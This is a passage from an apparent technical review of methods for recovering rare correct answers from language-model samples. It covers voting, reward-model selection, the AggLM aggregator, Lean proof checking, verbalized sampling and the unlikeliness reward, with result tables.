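The benchmarks contain some questions with rare correct answers, but too few for a loss on them to be obvious in an overall score. In the hardest group of questions from the earlier experiments, a rule that got wrong every question that best-of-n with the process model had solved would lose 5.8 points of overall accuracy on MATH-500, 3.8 on GSM8K and 4.5 on OlympiadBench, and a moderate gain on easier questions would offset that loss.

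A new rule can raise overall accuracy on one benchmark and lower it on another, depending on how many questions have rare correct answers. Suppose the rule loses 30 points on those questions and gains 5 points on all other questions. If one question in ten has a rare correct answer, overall accuracy rises by 1.5 points. If two in ten do, it falls by 2 points.

Multiple-choice tests are especially unsuited to measuring how much these methods reduce accuracy when correct answers are rare, because rare correct choices may be lucky guesses. Lucky guesses are less of a concern on AIME 2024, but it has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes the score by more than 3 points. CRISP's results do not separate questions by how often the generator was right. The grouping by Rakhsha and colleagues comes closest to a proper test, and it showed a loss of accuracy where expected.

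The defenders of these rules are probably right that little is lost with the reward models they used. By the earlier estimate, a reward model that ranks a correct answer above a wrong one in 79% of pairs will pick out a single correct answer among 99 wrong ones only about 10% of the time, so a filter that drops the correct answer rarely makes the result worse. With a reward model that is right in 99% of pairs, the same calculation gives 77%, and the filter would remove a correct answer that best-of-n would usually have picked.

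## Trials of methods that keep rare correct answers

A frequency filter can't return a correct answer that only one sample contains. Methods that try to recover such answers mostly add new information, such as a second round of reasoning, the output of a program or the result of a proof check. They can find correct answers that voting and best-of-n miss, but they usually use more computation, and some also replace correct answers with wrong ones.

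### Rescues and regressions

Ma and Zhang call any change from the majority vote's answer to a different one an *override*. An override is a *rescue* if it replaces a wrong answer with the correct one, and a *regression* if it replaces the correct answer with a wrong one. On the clock puzzle, changing 24 to 22 is a rescue, while changing 24 to 23 is neither. The effect on accuracy is

change in accuracy = (rescues − regressions) ÷ number of cases

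so a method with 5 rescues and no regressions gains exactly as much as one with 25 rescues and 20 regressions.

The experiment starts from the 16-sample votes on contest questions described earlier. It then collects eight more attempts at each question and overrides the vote only if at least k of the eight agree on a different answer. All eight come from one of three sources: the same model reasoning through the question again, the same model writing Python programs that are then run, or a different "helper" model reasoning through the question.

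The table shows rescues and regressions per 100 cases. Some of the figures are approximate, calculated from the published override rates and accuracy changes.

| Source of the eight attempts | Rescues, k = 5 | Regressions, k = 5 | Rescues, k = 8 | Regressions, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more reasoning | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, executed programs | 2.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0 |
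| More accurate helper | 9.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Less accurate helper | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.5 | about 0 |

More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result. When the vote was wrong, the eight new attempts usually did not agree on an answer, and 31% of the time at least five of them repeated the wrong one.

Executed programs did best with k = 6, where they produced no regressions and 2.6 rescues, only about 12% of the wrong votes. Requiring all eight programs to agree lost many rescues, mostly because at least one program failed to give a usable answer.

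A more accurate helper rescued the most votes, but it scored about as well alone. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored 69.6% by voting and 83.6% with help from Qwen3-30B at k = 5. A vote over Qwen3-30B's eight attempts, without DeepSeek's 16 samples, scored 84.0%. Less accurate helpers caused about twice as many regressions as rescues at k = 5, although the net loss was small enough to be due to chance.

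Some of these rescued answers had lost the vote, and others appeared in none of the 16 samples. A selection rule can rescue only the first kind. The samples contained a correct answer in only 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong, so even a perfect selector could have added only about 9 points of accuracy.

Real selectors fell well short of that limit. In earlier tests under a different protocol, Ma and Zhang had the generating model judge each of the five leading answers four times. Accuracy rose by 0.1 percentage points when they replaced the vote's answer only if all four judgments rejected it and all four accepted one alternative. When a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, chose among the five answers, accuracy rose by 4.9 points on one set of questions but fell by 1.1 points on another.

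### Models that read all the samples

A reward model scores each sample without seeing the others. An *aggregator* is a language model that reads the question and all the samples, then writes its own answer. It can choose an answer that only a minority of the samples gave, or combine a correct first half from one sample with a correct second half from another.

Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained an aggregator called AggLM from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Its prompt contains eight solutions, a warning that any or all of them may be wrong, and an instruction to write a corrected final solution. They trained it by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

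The researchers called a set of eight solutions "hard" if its most common answer was wrong and "easy" otherwise. They kept every hard set and added half as many easy ones. They tested the aggregator on four contests of 30 problems each. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four contests. "Thinking" means that the generator reasons at length before it writes a solution.

| Method | 1.7B generator, thinking | 8B generator, thinking | 1.7B generator, no thinking |
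|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 33.0% | 57.8% | 7.9% |
| Majority voting | 42.4% | 65.3% | 12.4% |
| Best-of-8, AceMath-7B | 37.6% | 57.8% | 14.5% |
| Same aggregator before training | 41.5% | 65.7% | 18.7% |
| AggLM | 46.5% | 68.9% | 19.9% |
| Correct answer among the eight | 54.7% | 74.1% | 21.9% |

AggLM beat voting and best-of-8 in every column and on each of the four contests. With the 1.7B thinking generator, it closed about a third of the gap between voting and coverage. Best-of-8 with the 8B generator was no better than a single random sample, so the reward model is a weak baseline here.

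In the third column, AggLM got 19.9% by aggregating eight samples written without thinking. The same 1.7B generator gets 33.0% from a single sample with thinking, so someone using that model would do better to take one sample with thinking than to aggregate eight without it.

AggLM's advantage over voting was largest when the leading answer had few votes. When most of the eight samples agreed, it did about as well as voting, so it either rarely rejected the majority answer or rejected correct and incorrect ones about equally often. If only one sample is correct and the other seven make the same mistake, AggLM probably still chooses the wrong answer most of the time.

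The mix of training examples strongly affected accuracy. Average accuracy was 41.7%, slightly below voting, when training used only hard sets, and 43.0% when it included all the easy sets as well. Zhao and colleagues explain that an aggregator seldom earns a reward if every set is hard, and gets too little practice at finding minority answers if most sets are easy. Training only on hard sets may also make a model too likely to reject correct majority answers. Mixes with 5% to 50% as many easy sets as hard ones all worked well.

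Compared with best-of-n, AggLM needs a training set with known answers and an extra round of reasoning for each question, but it can use fewer samples. With eight solutions, it beat majority voting over sixteen on three of the four contests.

### Tests and formal proofs

An exact check removes the disadvantage of rare answers. Lean, for example, is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that software can verify step by step. If a model writes 128 Lean proofs of a theorem and only one is correct, the software can identify that proof and return it. The accuracy of this method therefore equals coverage, the share of theorems for which at least one attempt is correct.

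He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, measured how many more theorems DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model trained to write Lean proofs, could prove with more attempts. On 200 held-out theorems, it proved 78.3% with 32 attempts each and 83.1% with 128. On miniF2F, a standard benchmark of formal mathematics problems, it proved 47.1% and 49.2%. The extra attempts found proofs that the model seldom writes, but raised the share of theorems proved by only 2 to 5 percentage points. Generating and checking 512 proofs took about two minutes on a machine with four graphics processors.

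The main requirement is a formal statement of the problem. Software translated many of the theorems in this experiment from ordinary language, and a valid proof of a mistranslated statement does not prove the original theorem. Most questions that people ask a chatbot have no formal version.

Tests on programs are easier to write but less exact, because a wrong program can pass them. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 programs per problem from one of their models. At least one program passed the tests on 95.1% of problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, but on only 89.6% in HumanEval+, which has more tests for the same problems. So on about one problem in eighteen, every program that passed the original tests was apparently wrong. More samples give more chances for a wrong program to pass, and best-of-n has the same weakness when the reward model is imperfect.

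Running a program can also help with questions that have no tests. Ma and Zhang had gpt-oss-20b write programs to answer contest questions, then compared running the programs with asking the model to predict their outputs. At one threshold, running them led to 15 overrides, which raised accuracy by 3.3 points but came from only five questions. The predicted outputs led to no overrides. A program that runs without errors may still solve the wrong problem, so a successful run is weaker evidence than a Lean proof.

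### Returning several answers

A system that returns several answers does not have to decide which one is right. In Ma and Zhang's experiment, a system returning the five most frequent answers would have included the correct one in a little under 87.7% of cases, compared with 78.4% for majority voting alone.

Keeping several answers also helps when a reward model is only moderately accurate. The reward model in the earlier estimate, which is right in 79% of pairs, ranks the only correct sample out of 100 first about 10% of the time and in the top five about 30% of the time.

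The disadvantage is that someone still has to choose an answer. A mathematician can check five candidates, but a person who doesn't know how often clock hands meet gains little from a list containing 24, 23 and 22.

Users often want a list in response to an open-ended request, and Liu and colleagues tested two ways to get one. They collected 50 answers per prompt, either by asking for one answer at a time or by asking the model to list all the answers it could. With a model picked at random for each prompt, listing raised the number of distinct answers from 13.7 to 27.8 but lowered average quality from 4.9 to 3.7. On another set of prompts, the listed answers were about two-thirds shorter, and answers further down a list tended to be worse. Listing still raised diversity coverage, the measure that combines variety and quality, from 9.9% to 18.1%.

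### Removing a bias from inside the reward model

If a reward model gives a rare correct answer a low score for a superficial reason, correcting the score could let best-of-n select that answer. Fein and colleagues correct scores without retraining the reward model. Their method uses the model's activations at the last token, which are the numbers that the final layer turns into a score.

To correct for length, they take pairs of correct answers to the same question, one wordy and one concise. They subtract the average activation of the concise answers from the average activation of the wordy ones and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that roughly represents wordiness. For each new answer with activation h, they remove the part that lies along p:

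corrected activation = h − (p · h) p

The final layer then computes the score from the corrected activation.

A test of the method used 807 school mathematics questions from GSM8K, with 64 answers to each from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Average best-of-64 accuracy over five reward models rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of the gain came from one of the reward models.

| Reward model | Correlation of score with length, before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
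|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.30 | 32.8% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.03 | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.02 | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.01 | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.02 | 65.8% | 65.7% |

The correlations show that only DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, scored longer answers to the same question much higher, so the correction had little to fix in the other four. Even after the correction, DeBERTa was about half as accurate as the best of the others, so replacing it would help far more than correcting it.

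Correcting for length can also make results worse. On open-ended prompts, the answers AllenAI-Llama-8B selected with the correction won only 46% of length-adjusted comparisons against those it selected without it. Removing a direction for agreement with the user did more damage, evidently because that direction carried useful information as well as bias. On questions from a multiple-choice version of GSM8K where the model would have chosen wrongly by itself, it accepted a correct suggestion from the user 96% of the time before the removal and 28% afterwards.

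Fein and colleagues say that this method cannot remove the sensitivity to model-specific style that they found in the same reward models, because style is mixed up with content and has too many sources for one direction to capture. Their check only partly supports this. After they removed one direction, a simple classifier could barely distinguish styles in four of the five reward models, much as it could barely distinguish long answers from short ones. But style may still affect the score even when the classifier can't detect it.

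None of the removed directions represents rarity itself, so a rare correct answer would benefit only if it was also, for example, unusually long or expressed more doubt. Researchers could look for a typicality direction in the same way, but they would need pairs of equally good answers that differ only in how common they are.

### Verbalized sampling and other ways to widen the pool

Some methods are meant to make rare answers more common among the samples. Zhang and colleagues proposed one, *verbalized sampling*, alongside their formula for typicality bias. As *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes, its prompt asks the model for several answers in one reply, each with a probability. Unlike a higher temperature, it does not make unlikely tokens more probable at each step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that it produces 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative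 writing.

Xu and colleagues found gains of a similar size. They had two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, write stories and continue passages from books, with 30 responses to each prompt. Verbalized sampling raised embedding diversity to between 1.4 and 1.9 times that of ordinary sampling, and language models acting as judges also rated the texts higher.

The benefit of verbalized sampling may come mostly from asking for several answers at once. Liu and colleagues compared it with their plain request for a list. On simple questions with a known set of valid answers, such as naming a country in North America, 50 answers to the plain request covered 89% of the valid answers with Llama 8B and 90% with GPT-4o. With the original verbalized sampling prompt, the figures were 79% and 69%. On open-ended prompts, the plain request also had higher diversity coverage, at 10.0% against 9.1% for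 Llama and 11.0% against 7.3% for GPT-4o. Adding the request for probabilities to otherwise similar prompts sometimes improved the results and sometimes made them worse.

Verbalized sampling needs no training, but it produces a list of answers without selecting one. If a reward model then makes the selection and gives common text higher scores, it may still reject the rare answers in the list.

Other methods change the generator. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* restores some layers of a chat model to their state before post-training. This increased diversity in three model families, even when the prompt used verbalized sampling. PRISM, by Xu and colleagues, trains a model on several different correct solutions to each problem and adds random noise to its internal representation of certain tokens, so that different noise leads to different solutions. With 64 samples per problem, the PRISM model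 found a correct answer to 7 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, compared with 3 for ordinary training on example solutions. But an older, simpler way of adding noise during training found a correct answer to 6, and all three methods solved 7 problems on AIME 2025.

### Rewarding unlikely proofs in training

Reinforcement learning can make rare correct answers even rarer. He and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT with GRPO, which samples a group of proofs for each theorem and makes the successful ones more probable. The trained model proved more theorems than the original with up to 16 attempts, but fewer with several hundred. Training had usually raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely, but almost never that of the least likely ones.

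When a model gets many attempts at each theorem, gains from training have to come from rare proofs. Suppose training makes every correct proof 20% more probable. If the model proves a theorem in half of its attempts, its chance of success with one attempt rises from 50% to 60%, but it was already almost certain to succeed at least once in 512 attempts. If it proves a theorem once in 512 attempts on average, a single attempt still almost always fails after training, but the chance of at least one success in 512 rises from 63% to 70%.

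The *unlikeliness reward* pays more for them. The program ranks the G proofs in a group from most probable (rank 1) to least probable (rank G), and gives each correct proof

reward = 1 − β × (G − rank) / G

while every wrong proof gets 0. He and colleagues set β to 0.25. In a group of 32, the most probable proof earns about 0.76 if it is correct, and the least probable earns 1.

The measure was how many of 9,600 training theorems each version of the model proved during one pass through the data, with 32 attempts at each theorem.

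| Training method | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| No training | 7,707 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward and two updates per batch | 8,065 |

The unlikeliness reward produced more than twice the gain of ordinary GRPO. Updating the model twice on each batch did almost as well but slowed training. All three modified versions also had a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, but a separate run with only that change brought no substantial improvement.

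The new reward slightly reduced success with one or two attempts, so it is a poor choice for a system that returns its first answer. In a larger experiment, the model trained with it proved 50.6% of miniF2F theorems with 128 attempts, compared with 49.2% for the starting model and 51.2% for a version DeepSeek had trained with ordinary GRPO. On the researchers' own held-out theorems, it scored 88.8%, compared with 87.5% for DeepSeek's version, a difference within the margin of error.

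The method also depends on Lean's exact check. If a reward model replaced it, training would give the largest rewards to rare wrong answers that the reward model scored as correct.
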